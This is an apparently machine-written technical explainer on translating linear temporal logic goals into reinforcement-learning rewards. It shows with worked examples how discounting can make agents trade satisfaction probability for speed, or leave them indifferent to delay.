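# "Eventually" as a goal for reinforcement learners: impatience, indifference to delay and the remedies in temporal-logic reward design

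## Background: rewards, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The rewards are numbers, and a designer normally writes the rule that assigns them. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about endless sequences of events, for instance that a robot eventually reaches its charger, or that it never enters a certain room. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking that computer systems behave correctly, and researchers have since used it to specify what reinforcement learners should do. The formula has to be translated into rewards, and a faulty translation can produce an agent that gives up some chance of success to finish sooner, or one that has no reason to hurry.

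Designers accept this because writing rewards by hand is "often tedious and error-prone" (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*), whereas a formula has one exact meaning and software can translate it automatically. It is also hard to use rewards to describe a behaviour independently of the environment, so *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) puts a logical language between the designer's wishes and the reward.

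### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a run, which is a random infinite sequence of states and actions.

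Suppose the agent receives reward r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discounted return of the run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its worth for each step of delay. Discounting keeps the total finite even when rewards never end: a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The value function of a policy assigns to each state the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy.

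Suppose a robot's task lasts three steps and γ is again 0.9. The robot receives a reward of 2 for the first step and nothing for the second. The third step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot receives 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A successful run has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, and a failed one has a return of 2. The values are easiest to compute backwards. Just before the third step the value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. One step earlier it is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and at the start it is 2 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 8.48. This equals the probability-weighted average of the two returns, 0.8 × 10.1 + 0.2 × 2. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates such values from experience, without first working out the environment's probabilities.

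### Reading a formula

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at each moment. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, use the example of a farming robot that weeds three fields. The proposition a is true while the robot is in the first field, b while it is in the second, and c while it is in the third. A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the propositions that are true there.

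Besides the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), LTL has operators for time:

- X φ ("next") is true now if φ is true at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true now if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true now if φ is true now and at every later step.
- ψ U φ ("until") is true now if φ is true now or at some later step, and ψ is true at every step before that.

So ¬b U a requires the robot to reach the first field eventually and to stay out of the second until it does. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that ¬φ never happens. Four formulas built from these operators are enough to illustrate most of the difficulties that arise with "eventually".

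| Formula | In words | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | Reach field a | c, c, a, then anything | c forever |
| G ¬b | Never enter field b | a, c, a, c, … | a, c, b, then anything |
| FG a | Reach field a and stay | c, a, c, a, a, a, … | a, c, a, c, … |
| GF a | Return to field a forever | a, c, a, c, … | a, a, a, then c forever |

The order of the letters matters because FG a requires a moment after which the robot never leaves the field, while GF a requires only that, at every moment, the robot will visit the field again. A robot that keeps alternating between two fields therefore satisfies GF a but violates FG a. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that familiar reinforcement learning exercises fit the same patterns. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered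 car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up.

### From a formula to an automaton

A policy as defined above depends only on the current state, while a formula may depend on the past. A robot that must visit field a and then field c has to remember whether it has already visited a to choose where to go from the yard. An automaton supplies that memory. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of the run one by one and updates its state, which records whatever in the history still matters for the formula.

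An automaton for finite sequences accepts or rejects its input when the input ends. An infinite run has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if, while reading it, the automaton visits at least one of its accepting states infinitely often. For F a, two states suffice. The automaton stays in the first until it reads a, then moves to the second, which is accepting, and remains there. For GF a, it moves to the accepting state whenever it reads a and to the other state whenever it reads anything else.

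FG a is harder, because no deterministic Büchi automaton, meaning one in which the input fixes every move, accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Suppose one did. It would have to accept a, a, a, …, and so would reach an accepting state after some finite number of a's. If the robot then spends a single step in c and returns to a for good, the run still satisfies FG a, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again after finitely many further steps. Inserting another c at that point, and repeating this forever, produces a run that leaves field a infinitely often and therefore violates FG a. But the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often on this run, so it accepts a run it should reject, which contradicts the assumption.

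A nondeterministic automaton avoids the obstacle by allowing several moves on the same input; it accepts a run if some series of moves passes the test. But the right move may depend on what happens later, and an agent in an uncertain environment must choose before it knows. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automaton that must guess, before each letter, whether it will be a or b. It accepts every sequence of the two letters, since some series of guesses is correct for each sequence. But if a fair coin chooses the letters, the probability of guessing correctly forever is zero.

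A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has an initial part with no accepting states and a final part that contains all of them. Once the automaton enters the final part, it can never leave, and the input determines every move. Where a formula requires a guess, the automaton makes it through a jump transition, which goes from the initial part to the final part without reading input. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, gave a direct translation from any LTL formula to an LDBA. In their construction, a jump is a guess about which "always" parts of the formula hold from then on, and the final part checks the guess against the rest of the run.

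An older option, the deterministic Rabin automaton, needs no guesses, but it requires certain transitions to recur forever and certain others to eventually stop. Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from this condition in 2014, and *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent trained this way may miss the best policy. Another common argument for LDBAs, which *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) relies on, is that they are smaller, since a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This argument holds for many formulas but not all, as Sickert and colleagues give a family of formulas for which even the smallest LDBA is doubly exponential.

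### The automaton for "reach a and stay"

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) draw a three-state LDBA for FG a in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*.

- State 0 is the start. The automaton remains there whatever it reads, and at any moment the agent may jump to state 1.
- State 1 is the accepting state. The automaton remains there as long as it reads a, and any other label sends it to state 2.
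- State 2 is a sink. It is not accepting, and nothing leads out of it.

When the agent jumps, it declares that it will stay in field a from then on. Consider a robot that visits c, a, c and then stays in a forever. If it jumps on its first visit to a, the next label is c, so the automaton moves to state 2 and cannot accept, whatever the robot does later. If it waits and jumps on its second visit, the automaton stays in state 1 for the rest of the run, so it visits that state infinitely often and accepts. If a robot never jumps, the automaton stays in state 0 and does not accept, even if the robot stays in field a forever.

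The jump is therefore a decision the agent has to learn, along with how to steer. This decision is risky because a learner moves forwards and, as Hahn and colleagues stress in their work on good-for-MDPs automata, cannot take back a wrong choice. An algorithm that already knows the environment can instead find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting states.

### The product process

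The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. A state of this product process is a pair: where the agent is, and which state the automaton is in. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment moves according to its own probabilities and the automaton reads the label of the new state. When the agent takes a jump, only the automaton moves. (Some authors, among them Jackermeier and Abate (2024) in *DeepLTL*, let the automaton read the label of the state the agent is leaving, which shifts its record by one step.)

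With three fields and the three-state automaton for FG a, there are nine pairs. When the robot is in field a, its situation depends on the automaton's state. In state 0 it has not yet committed to staying, in state 1 it must not leave, and in state 2 it has reached a dead end, where the formula can no longer be satisfied. Because the pair contains all the relevant history, a policy that depends only on the current pair is enough, and the product is again an ordinary Markov decision process to which standard learning algorithms apply. Jackermeier and Abate note that in practice nobody needs to build the whole product in advance, because the program can update the automaton's state at each step. Recent work, such as *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), still starts from this construction.

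The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ, written P[π ⊨ φ], is the probability that a run produced by π satisfies φ. In the product process, where the policy also chooses the agent's jumps, this is the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often. A policy is probability-optimal if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability.

For example, suppose that part of field a lies on a slope, where the robot has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into field c. It can always walk back from there. The rest of field a is level and safe, but the robot must cross a ditch to reach it. It crosses with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays stuck in the ditch forever. A robot that keeps to the slope is certain to slide out again and again and to return each time, so its satisfaction probability is 1 for GF a and 0 for FG a. A robot that heads for the level ground has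 a satisfaction probability of 0.9 for both. The probability-optimal policy is therefore to keep to the slope for GF a and to try crossing the ditch for FG a.

### Rewards come early, satisfaction never does

A learning algorithm has to improve the policy after finite stretches of experience, so it needs rewards at finite times, but satisfaction is a property of the whole infinite run. A finite stretch can prove that F a has succeeded but never that it has failed, and the reverse is true for G ¬b. For FG a and GF a it can prove neither if the environment may still move the robot into or out of field a. On the slope, the robot stays in field a for a hundred steps in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Those records would look like perfect success at FG a, even though the policy's true probability of success is zero.

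Yang and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can fully overcome this. They imagine an agent with two actions, one that leads to the goal with a small probability p and one that leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. It does not know which action is which, and until it has seen one of the outcomes it can only guess. After N attempts, the chance that it has seen either outcome is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than 10% for p = 0.0001 and a thousand attempts. For any number of attempts, there is an environment where p is so small that the agent will probably see neither outcome. The theorem extends this to every formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. For these formulas, finite experience cannot guarantee a nearly probability-optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

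Practical methods replace satisfaction of the formula with a reward that the learner can observe. A common choice is a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. A run in the product process satisfies the formula exactly when it receives infinitely many rewards of 1, but the learner maximises the sum of the rewards, which depends on how the designer discounts them.

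## What "eventually" says about time, and three meanings of "myopic"

A discount factor makes a reward worth less with each step of delay. Under most LTL formulas delay does not matter, so a designer who turns a formula into discounted rewards adds a preference that the formula does not contain. How much difference this makes depends on exactly what it means for delay not to matter.

### Adding a wait to a run

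A run has value 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so a policy's satisfaction probability is the average value of its runs. Adding a wait to a run means repeating the label of one step a finite number of times and then letting the run continue as before. Waits may be added at any number of steps, even infinitely many. The value is indifferent to delay if adding waits never changes it. In that case, only the probability of success matters for a policy that tries to reach field a, so reaching the field with probability 0.8 after ten steps is worth as much as reaching it with probability 0.8 after ten thousand.

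Researchers who verify software call this property stutter-insensitivity, where "stuttering" is the repetition of a label. *Structural Reductions and Stutter Sensitive Properties* (Paviot-Adet, Poitrenaud and colleagues, 2022) defines a property as stutter-insensitive if adding or removing repetitions makes no difference. Stutter-insensitive formulas can constrain the order of events but not the number of steps between them. Every LTL formula without the operator X is stutter-insensitive, a result that *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (Furia and Spoletini, 2009) credits to Leslie Lamport. Peled and Wilke later proved the converse, that any stutter-insensitive LTL formula has an equivalent without X.

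Six requirements show what the test does. In the fourth, the arrow means "implies".

| Requirement | A run | The same run with waits | Does the value change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | c, a, … | c (1,000 times), a, … | No |
| GF a | c, a, c, a, c, a, … | c, a, c, c, a, c, c, c, a, … | No |
| FG a | c, a, a, a, … | c (1,000 times), a, a, a, … | No |
| G (request → F answer) | request, answer, and so on | request (1,000 times), answer, and so on | No |
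| G ¬b | a, c, a, c, … | a, a, a, c, a, c, … | No |
| a within 3 steps | c, c, a, … | c, c, c, c, a, … | Yes, from 1 to 0 |

The waits that GF a allows may even grow. A robot that stays away from field a for one step, then two, then three, and so on, still satisfies the formula, although the share of its time spent in a tends to zero. A server may also answer each request more slowly than the last. A designer can use X to set a particular deadline, but *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that LTL cannot require only that some bound on the delay exists.

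A run can violate G ¬b at a particular step, but no single step completes it, and delaying a violation earns nothing. A robot that enters field b after a million steps has the same value, 0, as one that enters it immediately. This is true of plain LTL, but discounted LTL, a variant whose operators lose weight over time, gives higher values to runs that put off an unavoidable failure, as *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) explains.

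Only the deadline fails the test. It means that a holds now or at one of the next three steps, and each further step takes another X. Furia and Spoletini count 1,460 of them for four years measured in days. Removing waits from a run can never make it miss a deadline, but adding them can. Paviot-Adet and colleagues call such properties shortening-insensitive.

However, an X in the formula does not always mean that time matters. Bagatella and colleagues give their farming robot the task GF (a ∧ XF c) ∧ G ¬b, where ∧ means "and". This requires the robot to visit field a and afterwards field c, over and over, and never enter field b. If the robot visits both a and c infinitely often, every visit to a has a later visit to c, so the task is equivalent to GF a ∧ GF c ∧ G ¬b, which has no X. They also compare two paths through the automaton for this task. One repeats the states 0, 1, 2 forever and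 the other repeats 0, 1, 1, 2. The first reaches the accepting state, 2, once every three steps and the second once every four. The automaton accepts both paths because both reach state 2 infinitely often.

### The jump at infinity

If a robot stays in field c for n steps and then enters field a, the run has value 1 under F a, whether n is 10, 1,000 or 1,000,000. The value does not decline as n grows, but it is 0 if the robot stays in c forever.

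Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use a measure of distance between runs that makes this drop precise. Two runs that agree on exactly their first n labels are 2⁻ⁿ apart. The run that waits ten steps is about 0.001 away from the run that waits forever, and the run that waits a thousand steps is about 10⁻³⁰¹ away. Successful runs can be arbitrarily close to the run that fails and still have value 1. For G ¬b the value jumps in the opposite direction, from 0 for runs that enter field b, however late, to 1 for runs that never enter it.

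A value that is the same for every finite wait, but lower for waiting forever, must jump at infinity. Ordinary discounting avoids the jump by giving up indifference to delay. If the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching field a after n steps, the return is γⁿ. As n grows, this falls gradually towards 0, which is the return for never arriving.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy, with a guaranteed probability of success, if the objective is uniformly continuous. Roughly, this means that runs which agree for long enough always have nearly equal values. Discounted returns meet this condition. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, any two runs that agree for the first hundred steps differ in return by less than 0.0003. F a is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can agree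 for a million steps and still have the values 1 and 0. This difficulty underlies the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues.

It is also why F a is what Amjad and colleagues call a liveness property, meaning that no finite record can refute it. A finite record can neither refute nor confirm "every request is eventually answered". Whatever the record contains, the run violates the formula if only requests follow and satisfies it if only answers follow. A program that watches the system and reports "true", "false" or "undecided" will therefore always report "undecided". *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the same result for GF a and FG a.

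These results assume an observer who knows nothing about the environment. Someone with a map can tell that a robot has reached a dead end and that F a has failed.

### Certain success, infinite average wait

Even a satisfaction probability of 1 puts no limit on the average wait. Suppose the robot stands one step from field a, on a lane that is endless in the other direction. Each turn, it moves one step towards the field or one step away, with equal probability.

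Let p be the probability that the robot ever gets one step closer to the field than it is now. It does so immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves one step back and must then gain two steps, which happens with probability p². So p = 1/2 + p²/2, and the only solution is p = 1, which means the robot is certain to arrive.

Let T be the average number of steps it needs. It always takes one step, and with probability 1/2 it then has to gain two steps, which takes 2T on average. So T = 1 + (1/2) × 2T = 1 + T. No finite number solves this equation, so the average wait is infinite.

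*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) credits the example to Pólya (1921). In the study of programs that make random choices, it has become the standard illustration of the difference between terminating "almost surely" and terminating "positively". Winkler and Kovács (2025), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, explain that a program may do the first, terminating with probability 1, without doing the second, terminating in a finite average number of steps. A slight bias towards the goal makes the average finite, by a theorem that *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) states for random walks in general. If the robot moves towards the field with probability 0.6, the equation becomes T = 1 + 0.4 × 2T, which gives T = 5. F a assigns the same value to an average wait of five steps as to an infinite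 one.

The average time is infinite only because the lane is endless. In an environment with finitely many states, a policy that depends only on the current state and is certain to reach field a will take a finite time on average, though that time can still be long. If a wall 1,000 steps from the field always turns the robot back, the robot with the fair coin needs 1,999 steps on average to reach the field from one step away.

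### Three routes to field a

A smaller example shows the choice between probability and speed. A robot with the task F a stands at a fork where three routes begin. Once it sets off, it cannot switch routes.

| Route | Steps to field a | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 1 |
| Detour | 100 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2, if it succeeds | 0.9 |

The road and the detour are safe. The shortcut leads to field a with probability 0.9 and to a dead end with probability 0.1.

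Under F a, the road and the detour are both probability-optimal. The shortcut is worse, and would be even if the road took ten million steps. A deadline changes the ranking. For "a within 50 steps", the satisfaction probabilities are 1 for the road, 0.9 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. For "a within 5 steps", only the shortcut can succeed.

Most designers who write F a for such a robot presumably want it to take the road. But an agent that gives too much weight to speed takes the shortcut and fails one time in ten. If speed has no weight, the agent ranks the road no higher than the detour, and leaving the fork today no higher than leaving tomorrow. In the extreme case, this produces agents that wait forever.

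### Three meanings of "myopic"

Papers on LTL and reinforcement learning use "myopic" for more than one fault, and the same agent can be myopic by one paper's standard but not by another's.

Voloshin and colleagues use "myopic" to mean impatient, or willing to accept a lower satisfaction probability in return for earlier or more frequent success. They describe an agent choosing between a safe action, which leads it to an accepting state at every second step, and a risky one. If the risky action succeeds, the agent visits an accepting state at every step, but if it fails, the agent never visits one. When the odds are good enough, ordinary discounting makes the risky action the better choice, a result they call "catastrophic myopic behavior". A robot that takes the shortcut at the fork is impatient in this sense.

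Jackermeier and Abate use "myopic" to mean subtask myopia, in which an agent completes each part of a task by the best route for that part alone. They trace this fault to 2021 work by Vaezipoor and colleagues. Suppose the task is to reach field a and then field c, and field a has two gates. The near gate is 10 steps from the agent and 50 from field c. The far gate is 15 steps from the agent and 5 from field c. An agent that plans one part at a time goes to the near gate and needs 60 steps in all, although going through the far gate would take only 20. If the near gate also locked behind the agent, the agent could never reach field c.

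This failure comes from how the agent divides up the task, not from how strongly it favors speed, so even a perfectly patient agent can lock itself in behind the near gate. Conversely, Jackermeier and Abate call their agent non-myopic because it plans for the whole formula, but they train it with a discount on every step and accept that it may give up a little satisfaction probability for speed. By the standard of Voloshin and colleagues, that makes it mildly myopic.

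"Myopic" is also used more loosely to mean indifferent to delay. This is confusing, because a short-sighted agent gives too much weight to the near future, while an indifferent agent gives it no extra weight. A remedy for one fault can cause the other. In the three-route example, an impatient agent finds the shortcut attractive, and an indifferent agent rates the detour as highly as the road.

Bagatella and colleagues observe that success under an LTL formula depends on conditions that hold eventually, "independently of temporal distance", and add that this leads to "myopic behavior under naive optimization". They mean that the agent becomes impatient, though the remark could be misread as calling the indifference to delay itself myopic. They cite Voloshin and colleagues for the point, and "naive optimization" fits the ordinary discounted return that Voloshin and colleagues criticise. That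 return penalises delay, although the formula does not, so an agent trained on it will sometimes give up a certain success for a faster, riskier one.

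## Why ordinary discounting makes the agent impatient

Ordinary discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step before it arrives. An agent that can save steps by taking a risk therefore weighs the lower probability of success against the extra discounting on the safer route, and it takes the risk if γ is too low. In an environment with finitely many states, some γ below 1 is always high enough to prevent this if the agent has to reach its goal only once. But if it has to reach the goal repeatedly, raising γ can make it more willing to take risks.

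### Goals reached once

Suppose the robot at the fork receives a single reward of 1 when it reaches field a. The safe 10-step road is worth γ¹⁰, and the 2-step shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.9, is worth 0.9γ². The road is worth more only if γ⁸ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.987.

| γ | Road | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.812 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.366 |
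| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.898 | 0.905 |

The robot takes the shortcut at γ = 0.95 and fails one time in ten, but it takes the road at γ = 0.99. The ranking is the same if the robot instead receives 1 at every visit to an accepting state. Because the automaton for F a never leaves its accepting state, the rewards continue forever and every value in the table is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

If the road were closed, the detour would be the only safe route, and the robot would choose it only if γ⁹⁸ exceeded 0.9, which requires a γ above about 0.9989. With γ = 0.99, γ⁹⁸ is about 0.373, so the robot would prefer the shortcut even if the shortcut succeeded only 38% of the time.

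In general, if the safe route is k steps longer than a risky one that succeeds with probability p, the agent takes the safe route only if γᵏ > p. The smaller the risk, the higher γ must be. With eight extra steps and a 1% risk, γ must be above about 0.9987, though an agent that takes the risky route lowers its chance of success by only 1%.

In any finite environment, a high enough γ ensures that maximising the discounted return also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal. The product process has finitely many policies that fix one action for each state, and one of them always maximises the discounted return. As γ approaches 1, each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability, because discounting reduces the reward less and less for any finite delay. Once discounting lowers the value of the policy most likely to satisfy the goal by less than the gap between the highest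 and second-highest satisfaction probabilities, only a probability-optimal policy can have the highest value. But this gap and the delays depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

A designer who knows a lower bound on those probabilities can calculate a safe γ, but it may be useless in practice. Suppose the product process has n states and every possible transition has probability at least p. Under a fixed policy, it takes at most n/pⁿ steps on average to settle whether the agent will ever reach the goal, so discounting lowers the best policy's value by at most (1 − γ) × n/pⁿ. With ten states and p = 0.1, the bound on the average number of steps is 10¹¹, so the designer would have to set γ within 10⁻¹³ of 1 to guarantee a loss below 1%.

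Discount factors close to 1 also slow down learning. When a program computes values backwards, each sweep through the states is only guaranteed to reduce the error to γ times its previous size. A tenfold reduction can take 45 sweeps at γ = 0.95 and about 2,100 at γ = 0.9989.

### Goals reached again and again

A formula such as GF a requires accepting visits that never stop, and a reward at each visit makes their frequency matter. In the example of Voloshin and colleagues, the safe action, A, leads to a loop that accepts at every second step, and the risky one, B, leads with probability α to a loop that accepts at every step and otherwise to a dead end. Both loops begin equally soon, so the comparison can start from the first accepting visit:

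- Action A has the value 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).
- Action B has the value α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher value when α > 1/(1 + γ), or γ > 1/α − 1. For α = 0.6, this means γ > 2/3. At γ = 0.5, A is worth 1.33 and B 1.2, so the agent chooses A, the safe action. At γ = 0.9, the values are 5.26 and 6, and at γ = 0.99 they are 50.3 and 60, so the more patient agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time.

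Voloshin and colleagues state that when α is between 1/2 and 1, the agent takes B for any γ from 0 to 1. Their formula does not support this, for example when α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. The correct range is 1/α − 1 < γ < 1, which is empty if α is 1/2 or less. A small change to the example would make the original statement true for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the first accepting visit after A came one step later than the first after B, A would be worth γ/(1 − γ²), and the agent would choose it only if γ/(1 + γ) > α. Since γ/(1 + γ) is below 1/2 for every γ below 1, no discount factor would make the agent choose A when α is above 1/2.

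Even in the original example, a low γ doesn't always work, because for any γ above 0, some α between 1/(1 + γ) and 1 makes B the better choice. A low γ would also make the robot at the fork take the shortcut.

Jackermeier and Abate use the same example with α = 0.99 and report that B has the higher return for every γ between 0.01 and 1 (the exact lower limit is 1/99), a range that includes almost any discount factor a designer might choose. Here the loss is only one percentage point of satisfaction probability, which may be acceptable to a designer who values speed. But the same reward can lead to large losses. With γ = 0.99, the agent takes B whenever α exceeds about 0.503, so it can accept a nearly 50% chance of failing forever in order to make visits twice as often.

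Raising γ does not help, because the agent then compares average rewards. Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the rewards, which becomes the long-run average per step as γ approaches 1. This average is 1/2 for A. For B it is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is α. An agent with γ close to 1 therefore compares 1/2 with α, although A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability α.

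The loss grows as the safe loop gets slower. Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy certain to accept every ten steps is better than one that has a 50% chance of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts. But at γ = 0.99, the first policy is worth about 10.5 and the second 50. Under the long-run average, the risky policy would win even with an 11% chance of success, since the safe one earns only 0.1 per step. The loss has no bound that holds for all environments, because the safe loop can be arbitrarily slow.

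The long-run average does not cause this problem for F a. Once the robot reaches field a, it earns 1 at every step, so a finite delay at the start does not change the average. Raising γ towards 1 removes the penalty for arriving late but not the advantage of frequent visits.

Frequent visits can even lead the agent to choose certain failure. Hahn and colleagues test their own method on a model with two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends where none are possible, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The second has none but leads to a place where the agent can go on accepting forever, so its satisfaction probability is 1. Suppose that each chain lasts 20 steps and that the agent accepts at every step after completing the second. Under ordinary discounting, the first chain is worth (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) and the second γ²⁰/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the values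 are 12.8 and 7.2, so the agent takes the chain that is certain to fail. It switches only when γ²⁰ exceeds 1/2, at a γ of about 0.966. The agent needs a high γ here but a low one in the example with two loops, so an environment that contains both choices may have no suitable γ.

### The early reward schemes

The first scheme of this kind used Rabin automata, which have pairs of sets of transitions, one good and one bad. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, good transitions recur forever and bad ones eventually stop. Sadigh and colleagues (2014) proposed a fixed positive reward for the good transitions of one pair, a fixed penalty for its bad ones, and ordinary discounting. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy also does so when γ is high enough and the penalty is large enough. Hahn and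 colleagues refuted this with counterexamples on two small grids.

In the first grid, the robot must eventually stay in one of two good cells and must never enter a forbidden cell. In each cell it can rest or go. From the start, going leads to one good cell or the other. From a good cell, going leads back to the start or into the forbidden cell. A robot that goes once and then rests always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards resting in only one of the good cells, so a robot that lands in the other one earns more by leaving and trying again. If each outcome of going has probability 1/2, this robot's chance of success x satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2)x, which gives x = 2/3. The other pair gives the same result. The robot fails because the designer has to choose a pair in advance, not because of anything to do with speed. Büchi automata avoid this problem because they have no pairs.

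The second grid shows impatience. The robot must keep visiting green cells forever and never enter a blue one. One action guarantees this, while the other is a gamble that succeeds with probability p. The automaton has a single pair with no bad transitions, so the scheme reduces to a constant reward for each accepting transition. If p exceeds 1/2, gambling gives the highest average reward and, when γ is close to 1, the highest discounted return. The average rewards of the two loops give the same threshold. Using a different reward scheme, Hahn and colleagues computed the correct maximum probability of 1 on both grids and confirmed it with a model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly.

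Switching to another automaton does not fix the second failure. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) uses an LDBA, with a positive reward for reaching accepting states and a constant γ, and states that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. The second grid is a counterexample, since its automaton is a deterministic Büchi automaton and its rewards have the same form. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) also calls the constant-discount approach technically flawed, and credits Hahn's group with demonstrating the flaw.

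Discounting can change which policy is best because it scales the rewards of different policies by different amounts. At the fork, it multiplies the road's reward by γ¹⁰ and the shortcut's by γ², or about 0.60 and 0.90 at γ = 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) concludes that, for any γ, the expected discounted reward equals the undiscounted one multiplied by a positive constant, but this guarantees the same best policy only if the constant is the same for every policy. The paper also allows a second definition, in which the agent receives one final reward and the program updates its values as if there were no discount. The claim is true under that definition only because the definition removes the discount.

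A designer who has a model of the environment can catch such errors by testing. In *Mungojerrie* (2021), Hahn, Perez and colleagues present a tool that trains an agent with a chosen reward scheme and then calculates the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the goal. The tool includes the 2014 scheme, and they warn that this scheme may produce sub-optimal strategies.

### Why a cleverer discounted reward does not help

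The schemes above all use simple rewards. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that more elaborate rewards do not solve the problem either, even for F a. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. The designer must choose the rewards and γ so that, whatever those probabilities are, every policy with the highest discounted return is probability-optimal. The rewards may depend on the agent's history through a finite machine that remembers part of it.

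In the counterexample, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads straight to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, where at each step the agent stays with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal. The values of p and q are chosen after the designer has fixed the rewards and discount factor.

1. If p and q are both 1, the first action always succeeds and the second never does. The designer's rewards must therefore favour the first action by some margin ε.
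2. Because of discounting, there is a number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now lower q to just below 1. The agent will almost certainly wait more than t steps, so the second action still looks nearly as bad as before, but it is now certain to reach the goal eventually.
4. Lower p as well, by so little that the first action keeps its advantage. The agent still chooses the first action, which sometimes fails, over the second, which never does.

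Consider a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with γ at 0.99. If the first action succeeds with probability 0.99 and the average wait after the second is 1,000 steps, the first action is worth 0.980 and the second 0.089. If the designer raises γ to 0.9999 and the average wait is 100,000 steps, the two actions are worth about 0.990 and 0.091.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every finite environment has a high enough γ, because the γ required depends on the environment and no single γ is high enough for all of them. The proof does not rely on the machine having finite memory, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. According to Alur and colleagues, a small modification extends it to safety formulas such as G ¬b.

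Safety formulas also reveal a second obstacle, which is that a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make the worst policy look best. Suppose a robot must never leave a ledge. It can stand still, which is perfectly safe, or jump, which always fails. If the estimates are off by a tiny amount δ, standing still may appear to carry a risk δ of slipping at each step, and jumping may appear to have a chance δ of reaching permanent safety. Under these estimates, a robot that stands still forever is certain to slip eventually, so the best policy is to jump at once. In the real environment, jumping satisfies the formula with probability 0, while standing still satisfies it with probability 1. With discounted returns, the best policy under a sufficiently accurate estimate is also nearly best in reality.

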